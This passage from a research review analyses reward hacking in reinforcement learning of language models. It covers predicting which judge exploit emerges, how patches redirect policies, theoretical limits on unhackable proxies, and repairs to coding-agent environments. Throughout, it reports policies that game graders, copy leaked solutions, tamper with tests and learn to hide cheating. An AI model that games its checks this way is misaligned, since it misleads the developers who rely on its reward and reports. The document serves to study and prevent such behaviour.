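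Lyu and colleagues' main runs nearly followed this pattern. The first exploit took off at a step roughly equal to 281 divided by its rewarded attempts per step raised to the power 1.03, which gives step 43 for A and step 119 for B. The number of rewards needed was only roughly constant, since exploits had earned between 234 and 804 when they took off.

An exploit's rate of reward also rises as training reinforces it. Moya and colleagues show why in a simplified, continuous model of training. Accepted errors push the update towards more errors in proportion to their share of all accepted responses, so the push strengthens as that share grows. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the winning exploits earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate before their rapid growth began.

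### A test with planted exploits

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each response with the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 patterns that such judges sometimes accept by mistake, 13 of them from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of automatic graders for mathematics. The patterns include a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a claim, with no working shown, that the answer is correct.

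The untrained policy almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern received each dose once. Propensity therefore varied independently of the false-positive rate. They measured propensity from 4,000 sampled responses, and the false-positive rate by showing the judge each pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

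The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each and used seven judges. An exploit took off in 12 of the runs. The criterion was a rise of at least five percentage points, at two checks in a row, in the share of test answers that showed the exploit and were wrong but still accepted by the judge.

| Score | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern took off first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
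| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. The researchers calculated it over 24 of the runs, including those without exploitation. By this measure, exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate, probably because the judges reject many patterns almost every time, and either score can rule those out. Exposure is more useful for choosing among the patterns that a judge accepts. In five of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

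A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether a policy would exploit it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* had found that a policy exploited a judge fine-tuned for grading but not the less accurate model it was made from. Lyu and colleagues found a similar result with these two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted the lone brace on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

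Planted patterns made up a large share of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, about a quarter. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure ranked differently from one of its two factors, the policy's production rate and the judge's acceptance rate. In one run, the policy produced the lone brace 2.5 per cent of the time and the judge accepted it 69 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 and 86 per cent for "Thought process:". The brace took off first, at step 40. In another run, a bare claim of correctness took off before an imitation system message that the policy produced more often, because the judge accepted the claim three times as often.

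The pattern with the higher exposure won all six of these runs. However, the researchers trained a policy only if its top exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest, and they dropped one planned pair because its ranking was too uncertain. The six runs therefore provide little evidence about near ties. The exploits also took off earlier than predicted, at 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted step, though still within the wide windows the researchers had allowed.

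### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No exploit became common on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, although some were initially rewarded as often as 9.4 times per step.

GRPO's advantage explains part of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight. An accepted rollout scores 1, which is 1 − q above the mean, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives

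advantage of an accepted rollout = √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of eight rollouts, that rollout has an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of responses on hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

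An exploit also has to beat the group average to grow. Exploit A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, grows on hard problems, where the average is 20 per cent. On easy problems, where the average is 65 per cent, training suppresses it even though it earns six rewards per step. Exploit B succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so it would still grow on easy problems, but slowly.

Lyu and colleagues capture this in a second score:

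propensity × (false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mainly because it gives low ranks to the exploits that stayed flat on easy problems. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two sources, which slightly weakens the evidence that difficulty itself made the difference.

Golechha, Black and Bloom report a similar effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters in coding environments with three planted loopholes. Hacking became more consistent after they moved to harder problems, which a much stronger model solved only about 5 per cent of the time.

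In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 coding runs, in which the policy could earn full reward by writing its own weak tests or by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. Hacking became dominant sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings. They suggest that once the hard problems arrive, few correct programs compete with the exploit.

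Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) seems to contradict the result on easy prompts. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model to write short texts under constraints such as "no commas", and secretly added reward whenever a text contained the word "silver". When the constraints were almost impossible to meet, half of the texts contained the word after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 and 51 steps in two versions where the model could meet the constraints from the start, and 58 and 77 steps where it could improve gradually. The model therefore learned the hack faster when the task was either very hard or very easy.

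The difference probably comes from how each setup combined the reward for the exploit with the reward for the task. Lyu and colleagues' judge gave 1 or 0, so an exploit could never earn more than a correct answer. Prime Intellect added the secret bonus to the task score. When every text already met the constraints, only the word "silver" made one rollout score higher than another. Easy prompts may therefore protect against exploits that replace the task, but not against those that earn extra reward on top of the task score.

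### Blocking one exploit

To simulate a patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs on hard problems, adding a rule that rejected one pattern and left the judge's other verdicts unchanged. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate gave different predictions with the rule in place. Use of an exploit rose rapidly in all four runs.

| What the rule blocked | Prediction from exposure | Result |
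|---|---|---|
| The pattern the judge accepted most often (two runs) | The original winner wins again | Correct in both |
| The original winner, with the fine-tuned judge | The runner-up by exposure wins | Correct |
| The original winner, with a mathematics model as judge | The imitation system message wins | Wrong: a claim to have used "advanced algorithms" won, though it ranked third |

The three correct predictions were also fairly accurate about timing. Use of the exploits began to rise sharply at steps 60, 80 and 50, compared with predicted steps of 55, 61 and 66. The false-positive rate alone predicted none of the four winning exploits, and propensity alone predicted two.

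The success rate of three out of four overstates how well exposure predicts which exploit follows a patch. Only two of the runs blocked the exploit the policy had learned, and the prediction was right in one of them. The other two repeated earlier runs with the same policy, judge and random seed, so it is less surprising that the policy learned the same exploit again. They do show that fixing the judge's most obvious flaw can leave the outcome unchanged if the policy rarely tries to exploit it.

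The prediction may have been wrong because the judge accepted the imitation system message 30 per cent of the time but also accepted 26 per cent of the policy's ordinary output, so the exploit had almost no advantage over an average response. The second score corrects for this, yet it wrongly predicted that a bare claim of correctness would win. That claim started at 2.15 rewarded attempts per step and the actual winner at 2.04, so the outcome could easily have been due to chance.

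Blocking the first exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In the invented case, the delay would be about 76 steps, because B's exposure is much further below A's. A patch delays exploitation longer when the next exploit has a much lower exposure, and developers could check this before deciding whether a patch is worth making.

The simulation applied each patch from the first step, with the policy restored to its starting point. Ji and colleagues similarly retrained the medical agent from scratch with an English instruction. If developers instead patch a run and let it continue, the policy may already have stopped trying some exploits and begun to favour others, so they would need to measure its propensities again.

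Some patches also change how often the policy tries other exploits, or even the one they target. In Prime Intellect's experiments, telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours made "silver" take off at step 41 instead of step 64. In a three-billion-parameter model, the shift was smaller, from step 66 to step 53. The company hypothesises that mentioning metals in the instruction may have encouraged the model to write about them more than the prohibition discouraged it.

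Golechha and colleagues saw a similar result after fine-tuning four models on documents describing the planted loopholes. The documents taught the models about the exploits but mostly did not make them try the exploits more often. During reinforcement learning, two of the four models learned to hack. All four learned to hack when the prompt also described the exploits and explicitly asked the models not to use them. An instruction that names an exploit may therefore do harm if the policy would seldom have tried it unprompted.

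Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, followed a much longer sequence of patches. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose strategies under 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of which were real regulations with later amendments removed. After each training iteration, the program added a new rule to the prompt against every successful loophole, and strategies that broke a new rule received no reward.

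The model kept finding loopholes, and its strategies matched 61 per cent of the amendments that regulators had made. It also tended to find the loopholes in the order regulators had closed them. Liu and colleagues conclude that patches redirect the policy towards subtler loopholes. But they gave a higher reward to strategies that beat the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep searching in a way that ordinary training does not. The historical order would fit the exposure account if the model also proposed the best-known loopholes most readily. We can't tell whether it did, because the researchers did not measure how often the untrained model proposed each one.

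### When one exploit displaces another

Exposure predicts only the first exploit to take off. In four of Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, the pattern that the policy produced more often took off first, although the judge accepted the other pattern more readily. In three of those runs, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. Its initial rate had been at most 1.46 rewarded attempts per step, lower than that of any exploit that took off in the main runs.

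The changing group average explains these takeovers. At the start, most responses are attempts at the problem, and the judge accepts about a fifth of them. Both A and B score well above that average, and A spreads first because the policy samples it more often. Once A fills nearly every group, the average rises to A's acceptance rate of 60 per cent. A then has no advantage, but B, at 90 per cent, is still above the average and starts to replace A.

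Pattern B can replace the first exploit only if the policy still produces B. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing B by the time it would have been rewarded, so the first exploit remained. In all six runs with a later exploit, including two of the main runs and one with a blocked pattern, the later exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the one before it.

Exploits can follow one another without any patches. Ji and colleagues' unpatched medical run, in which three shortcuts appeared in turn, might be an example. Under an accept-or-reject reward, the sequence should stop at an exploit that the judge accepts nearly every time, because no other response can then earn much more than the average reward.

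Deng and colleagues report a possible parallel in code. When the prompt showed the policy some example tests, many of the early programs that passed only those tests were genuine but mistaken attempts, and few plainly hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coding later came to dominate, probably because it passes the visible tests more reliably than a mistaken program does, though Deng and colleagues do not report the two pass rates. They emphasise another factor, how strongly success on one problem makes the policy hack on others. Exposure does not account for this because it assigns each exploit a single rate.

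### Other influences on timing

Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that hacked more often before training did not always become a heavy hacker sooner. This doesn't directly contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits within one run, under the same policy, prompts and learning rate, whereas Deng and colleagues compared separate runs, where these conditions can differ. Generating more rollouts per prompt made hacking occur earlier, as expected from the exposure formula, and changing the learning rate or the order of the problems also affected its timing.

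The researchers built a simulator that accounts for these conditions. For each training problem, it tracks the probability that a response is correct, a hack or neither. It then draws a simulated batch, scores it as GRPO would and updates the probabilities, including those for other problems. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict when hacking would take over in a model about seven times larger. Its typical error over eight training set-ups was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for predictions based on five actual runs of each set-up.

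The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training runs, these orderings delayed the point at which half the responses were hacks by 97 per cent on average, compared with four standard orderings. But the simulator puts every hack in one category, so it cannot predict which exploit will come first or which will follow a patch.

An exploit that accompanies good work may also spread sooner. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with a reward made up of a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They attribute the two exceptions to the rarity of the features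 in those settings.

They compared these times with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in answers that did the task well. Hacking began by step 116 in the three settings with ratios from 0.91 to 1.09, and after step 300 in the three with ratios from 0.53 to 0.86. A preference for particular words took hold at step 116 in a general instruction-following task but at step 460 in a medical one. Because the bonus is added to the task score, a feature that tends to appear in poor answers may lose more in task score than it gains in bonus. This explanation is tentative and has not been tested as a prediction, since there were only six runs and the ratio was measured after training had begun.

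*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a different warning sign in coding runs. It probes what the policy has learned about the grader, using a fixed set of programs that pass the grader but fail the real task. This measure rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did and predicted later hacking even while hacking was still rare. Developers could complement an exposure audit by tracking this measure during training, after the policy's original propensities have changed.

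### Rare exploits and agents with tools

In Lyu and colleagues' control runs, which had no planted exploits, no exploit took off within 300 steps. Their theory predicts this, because even if a judge had accepted every stray pattern, the policy would have earned fewer than 0.03 such rewards per step. But the control runs leave open whether exposure predicts exploits that arise naturally. Such exploits did arise in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where policies learned to submit empty symbols and gibberish without any planting.

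Prime Intellect's model also learned its exploits without anyone planting them in it, although the company designed the flaw in the reward. In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus for using a particular word.

| Word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
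| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer to emerge, but the delay was not proportional to their rarity. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only 1.6 times as long. One reason may be the learning rate, which was 100 times higher than in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to emerge. A single experiment is too little evidence for that, especially since the word frequencies may be imprecise. The percentages match counts out of 640 stories. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" had appeared once, and its true frequency could have been several times higher or lower.

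Rarity also limits any audit before training. A pattern missing from all 4,000 of Lyu and colleagues' samples could still earn up to 0.19 rewards per step. By their formula, it would take off at around step 1,600, which is harmless in a run of 300 steps but not in a much longer one. (This extends the formula far beyond the range in which they tested it.)

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried to estimate how often rare coding exploits occur without waiting for them to appear. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that steered it towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text by itself. Early estimates were too low by factors of several hundred to about 100,000. One reason is that the early exploits mostly looked accidental, with no mention of cheating in the reasoning, so the steering text did not capture how the model usually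 arrived at them. The trend in the estimates did identify which types of exploit would emerge, but the test was easy, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model that solved mathematics problems without tools, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examines agents with tools. It compares two related DeepSeek models and finds that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking. But it measures exploits in finished models and does not use exposure to predict the order in which exploits appear.

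Exposure remains a hypothesis for tool-using agents. If it holds, shortcuts that need one easy action should tend to appear before those that need several. If an exploit needs three independent actions and the policy takes each one 10 per cent of the time, it will complete the exploit only 0.1 per cent of the time. Skipping a search might therefore appear well before tampering with a test file. EleutherAI found that simpler exploits tended to emerge earlier, with exceptions.

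Graded rewards, such as the medical agent's, would also require replacing the false-positive rate with a measure of how far rollouts with the shortcut score above the group average. To test the account on that agent, researchers would need to know how often the untrained policy gave very short answers, skipped the search or wrote in Chinese, and what reward each behaviour earned, but Ji and colleagues report neither the frequencies nor the rewards.

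## Why a list of penalties tends to stay incomplete

Exposure can help predict which exploit will follow a patch, but not whether the exploits will run out. Three well-known arguments suggest that they often won't. All three depend on assumptions that may not hold for a language agent in training, and under other assumptions a short list of patches can be enough.

### Forbidding one route at a time

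Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the problem informally in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose a system searches for the action that best meets some criterion, and its designers add a penalty to rule that action out. The criterion has not changed, so the next-best action is likely to be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

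His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine, and after that to research a new drug that isn't on any list. When the programmers penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it willingly. After one more penalty it returns to the chores, and the problem seems to be solved. But the AI later gains the ability to alter people's brains directly, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

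Each patch in this story works until the AI gains new options, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch will last.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must search for whatever meets its criterion, so that blocking one action leads it to another. Second, it must have too many options for anyone to check. Noughts and crosses has so few that designers could forbid the centre square and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must lack an exact test of what they want. A chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches for bad positions, because the rules define a win. Even so, if a poor chess program kept making the mistake of moving its queen to the right edge of the board, forbidding that move might lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

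Language agents clearly have too many options to check, but they fit the first condition less well because GRPO reinforces what the policy already produces rather than searching for the best available action. The next exploit therefore need not resemble the blocked one. The medical agent's return to short answers that escaped the length penalty fits Yudkowsky's description, but its later switch to Chinese does not. How well agents fit the third condition depends on the task, since a program can check a number far more exactly than it can check a medical explanation.

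Yudkowsky concludes that designers should confine a system to approved strategies instead of forbidding bad ones. The reference list of tool calls that restrained the chemistry agent was close to this. On a small scale, developers build systems that maximise a goal subject to ad hoc penalties, as the medical agent's reward shows. One commenter on Yudkowsky's article accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build such a system, because the design looked doomed.

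### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a related problem mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot keeps raising a proxy as far as it can, but the proxy counts only J of the attributes, where J < L.

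They prove that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further, move the freed resources to an attribute the proxy includes, and raise its score.

The result may be tolerable if the lowest possible value is not very bad. If it is very bad, a second theorem shows that the loss can exceed any given limit under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before.

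Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy counted only two attributes, overall value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two they were. If the proxy weights its two attributes equally, the system ends with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Five units of each of the four attributes would give 20.

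*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents shift their effort towards the tasks that others can measure.

However, a language agent does not always face such a trade-off. The medical agent did, because its answers became less complete when it dropped doubtful claims to raise its support rate. But when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded only precision, their model also made more supported claims, although the reward did not count them. The theorems describe what happens once the proxy has risen as far as it can, and a policy partway through training can often still improve in several ways at once.

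The model also covers rewards that omit an attribute, but not rewards that measure one incorrectly. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge accepted a single brace as a correct answer, so the reward included the right attribute but measured it badly.

### Nine units of effort

Whether successive patches help depends partly on how the attributes combine. Suppose an agent divides nine units of effort among three attributes, a, b and c. The original proxy rewards only a, and each patch adds one more attribute. The agent splits its effort evenly among the rewarded attributes and puts none into the rest. The last two columns of the table give the true value under two assumptions about how the attributes combine.

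| Attributes in the proxy | Effort on a, b, c | Value if √a + √b + √c | Value if a × b × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| a, b | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 | 27 |

With the sum of square roots, each patch helps, because plenty of one attribute partly makes up for the lack of another. But nothing improves with the product until the last patch, because a single zero makes everything worthless. Some qualities of an answer combine this way; a complete and well-supported answer, for example, is useless to someone who can't read the language it is in. In such cases, developers who test patches one at a time might discard the first because it made no difference, even though the second cannot work without it.

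A longer list of attributes makes both cases worse, but not equally. With the sum of square roots, a proxy that counts k attributes yields a value of 3√k. If there are 100 attributes, the first patch adds 1.24, the last adds 0.15, and a proxy with ten attributes achieves about a third of the possible value. Each patch therefore helps, even if the list is never completed. With the product, the value stays at zero until the proxy includes all 100 attributes.

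The outcome also depends on how far the agent pushes the proxy. Suppose the agent starts with one unit of effort on each of a, b and c and six units unused, so the product is 1. If the proxy rewards only a, the agent can first put the unused effort into a, which raises the product to 7. To increase a further, it has to take effort from b and c. The product falls to 2 when the allocation is 8, 0.5 and 0.5, and to zero when it is 9, 0 and 0.

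In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues often found this rise and fall in experiments across a wide range of environments and reward functions. If training stops when the unused effort runs out, or if something keeps every attribute at one unit or more, the three proxies in the table give products of 7, 16 and 27. In either case, each patch helps even though the attributes cannot replace one another.

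The claim that patching fails is therefore too general. In this example, a patch achieves nothing only if the agent optimises hard enough to strip out the attributes the reward omits and nothing else can make up for their loss. Under those conditions, an endless list of omissions makes the failure permanent. When attributes can replace one another, an endless list only means that later patches bring smaller gains.

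Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can do well with a proxy that is never complete, provided they keep revising it. At each review, the designers choose the attributes for which a small increase would, at that point, add the most value for the resources used. Small gains in the proxy are then also gains in true value. This assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only slowly between reviews. Without the assumption about waste, the robot could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

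If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes fixed, the process reaches the best possible outcome. In the example with square roots, suppose the designers start at 9, 0 and 0. Rewarding only a and b leads to 4.5, 4.5 and 0. Rewarding a and c while holding b fixed then gives 2.25, 4.5 and 2.25. The value is now 5.12 out of a possible 5.20, although the proxy never counted more than two attributes at once. But the designers have to know at every review which attributes are scarce. In the medical case, they would have had to notice the Chinese answers before acting on them.

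### How rare an unhackable proxy is

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They give the example of a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms earns more true reward. Adding the bedroom to the proxy is enough to fix this, although the proxy still omits the kitchen. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, but no increase in its proxy score can come with a decrease in the true reward.

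The patch works because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable again. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and succeeds 60% of the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The patched proxy gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0, but their true rewards are 0.6 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

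Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy's action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. If the true reward distinguishes between any of the policies in the set, an unhackable proxy must either rank them all exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

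*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. At any policy, one small change raises the true reward fastest and another raises the proxy fastest. Unless these changes point in exactly the same direction, a third change raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. With billions of possible adjustments, an exact match everywhere is very unlikely.

Training will not necessarily make a harmful change just because one exists. It roughly follows the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and a small step in that direction lowers the true reward only if it points more than 90 degrees away from the direction that raises the true reward fastest. Training on a hackable proxy can therefore improve a policy for a long time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly argues that comparing how two rewards rank policies ignores how training proceeds. Some errors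 in a reward are harmless, while others slow training even though they don't change the ranking.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that the original proof overlooked. The result has limited practical use because the proof starts with the true reward and alters it until two policies tie, and designers who knew the true reward well enough to do this would have little need for a proxy.

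The theorem about open sets does not strictly apply to an actual language model either, because it assumes that a policy can set its probabilities separately in every situation. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, according to Yang and colleagues, which allows some 16 billion two-token sequences. The eight-billion-parameter version has too few weights to adjust its behaviour independently after each one. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets without an open set sometimes allow a useful unhackable proxy and sometimes don't, so whether one exists for language models remains an open question.

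The widely read survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states these results more strongly. It describes unhackable proxies as "very rare" in complex environments and cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as proving that reward hacking should be expected by default. The first statement omits the result for finite sets, and the second depends on how hard the system optimises and how far the omitted attributes can fall.

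Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even when its only fault is giving a low score to behaviour that would be very good in reality. A dishwashing robot's reward is technically hackable because it would not reward the robot for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find a way to do so. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and they noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it. Even so, they conclude that developers should limit either the range of policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

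### When a short list may be enough

An incomplete list of patches can work if the policy can reach only a few exploits, developers can find them, and the remaining exploits take more effort than their reward justifies. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that policies drift into a proxy's blind spots because high reward is easier to obtain there. If a patch makes an exploit as hard as doing the task properly, the exploit loses that advantage even though the blind spot remains.

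Whether a proxy counts as hackable also depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* uses a looser one that compares the final policy only with the base policy, so a proxy can rank many policies wrongly and still pass. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under the conditions of its main theorem, a proxy repaired with feedback is no longer hackable in this sense. This does not conflict with Skalse and colleagues' result, which concerns a much stricter requirement.

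A single penalty was enough in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges. The researchers trained the most susceptible model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in different runs) whenever they detected the hack. The true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training. This was a favourable case, because the researchers already knew the loophole and could detect its use.

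*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. An automated adversary searched for answers that exploited a grading rubric, and the program then rewrote the rubric to stop them. The adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 patched rubrics, or 84 per cent. But over successive rewrites, the average lead of an exploit over an honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. An exploit with almost no lead gives GRPO little to reinforce, so the patches may have worked even though they did not eliminate the exploits. The 540 exploits recorded in the run all came from these two rounds, so it is unclear how often a third attack would have succeeded. It is also unclear whether a policy in training would have found something the adversary missed.

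Patches can also create new problems. In their survey, Yang and colleagues point out that each term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, as happened with the language reward in M-Thinker. They also warn that penalising visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide them.

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against successive patching. Their model kept finding loopholes in simulated regulations as the list of patches grew. They report that patches written by a language model often closed only a shallow version of a loophole and left the underlying mechanism in place. Larger penalties slowed the search for loopholes but did not stop it.

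Their figures fit this explanation. The model's first ten strategies in each environment covered 60.9 per cent of the loopholes that regulators later closed, and the whole run covered only 61.3 per cent, even though about 91 per cent of all its strategies matched one of those loopholes. The later strategies therefore seem mostly to have reused loopholes that the program had already tried to patch. If so, the list stayed incomplete more because each patch was too narrow than because the rules had endless flaws.

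Training also affected how many loopholes the model found. With the same number of attempts, a model that saw the growing list of patches but never updated its weights found only 42.8 per cent of the historical loopholes, fewer than the 53.8 per cent that the untrained model found in a single round of sampling with no patches. The patches may have worked better against a model that was not learning from its successes, though the fixed model may also have repeated itself.

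## Repairing the training environment for coding agents

Liu and colleagues patched loopholes by adding rules, many of which left the underlying mechanism in place. In software tasks, developers can often remove the mechanism itself, because the flaw is in files, tests or network access that they control.

A typical task starts from an old version of a real software project. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and works in a container, an isolated system holding the project's files and some tools. When it finishes, a program runs tests on the changed code. The reward is usually 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The project's own programmers have already solved the problem, and a copy of their fix may still be in the container.

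| Flaw | Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The container holds or can download a solution | Copy the solution | Delete the copies and cut network access |
| The agent can change the grading files | Alter the tests or the score | Restore the original files before grading |
| The tests check too little | Write code that works only in the tested cases | Add better tests |

Deleting a leaked solution has an advantage over penalising its use, because a penalty works only when a detector catches the copying. If 10 per cent of rollouts copy a solution and the detector catches four-fifths of them, the other 2 per cent of all rollouts still earn the full reward, and training can reinforce whatever form of copying the detector misses. Once the leaked solution is deleted, trying to copy it earns nothing. Weak tests are harder to repair, because a new test has to reject wrong solutions without rejecting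 correct ones.

### Leaked solutions in Maco-RL

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on a mixture of software, terminal and office tasks. In one set of tasks, CodeWorld, the agent must add a feature to a project from a written specification. In an early run, the agent copied existing solutions in 12.33 per cent of CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84 per cent of those that earned a reward.

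These figures imply that a rollout that copied was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't, though some of this difference may come from which tasks had leaks. Like GRPO, the training method gives a success a larger advantage when success is rare in its group, so it reinforced copying most strongly on tasks the policy could rarely solve without copying.

The policy had found solutions in version histories, build outputs and spare copies of the projects. Zhang and colleagues deleted these and protected the test files from tampering. The repair probably helped, but they do not report how often the policy copied solutions afterwards.

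Benchmark scores can't fill this gap, because models had also copied solutions during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench, two public sets of software tasks. A separate test set does not expose a shortcut if it contains the same leak. After training, the final model passed 39.9 per cent of FeatureBench's tests, two percentage points more than before.

The office tasks had a different flaw. A judge gave high scores to rollouts full of malformed tool calls, including a perfect score for one with 90 rejected calls in 144 turns. Two steps later, every office rollout in the update contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed. Fixing the flaw took three repairs, and the researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint before each one.

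| Restarted from step | Repair added | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Subtract 0.1 for each malformed call | Performance deteriorated again at step 146 |
| 130 | Halve the token limit and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 | Reward collapsed at step 187 |
| 170 | End the rollout at the first malformed call, with no reward | Training stayed stable to step 270 |

The final repair removed the entire reward from any rollout with a malformed call, whereas a deduction of 0.1 could leave most of it. But the stable period lasted only 100 steps, and the first repair had held for 76, so it is too early to call the final repair permanent.

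### Searching for leaks before training

Zhang and colleagues repaired CodeWorld after the policy had begun copying solutions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an attempt to find such leaks before training two much larger models. The procedure had four steps:

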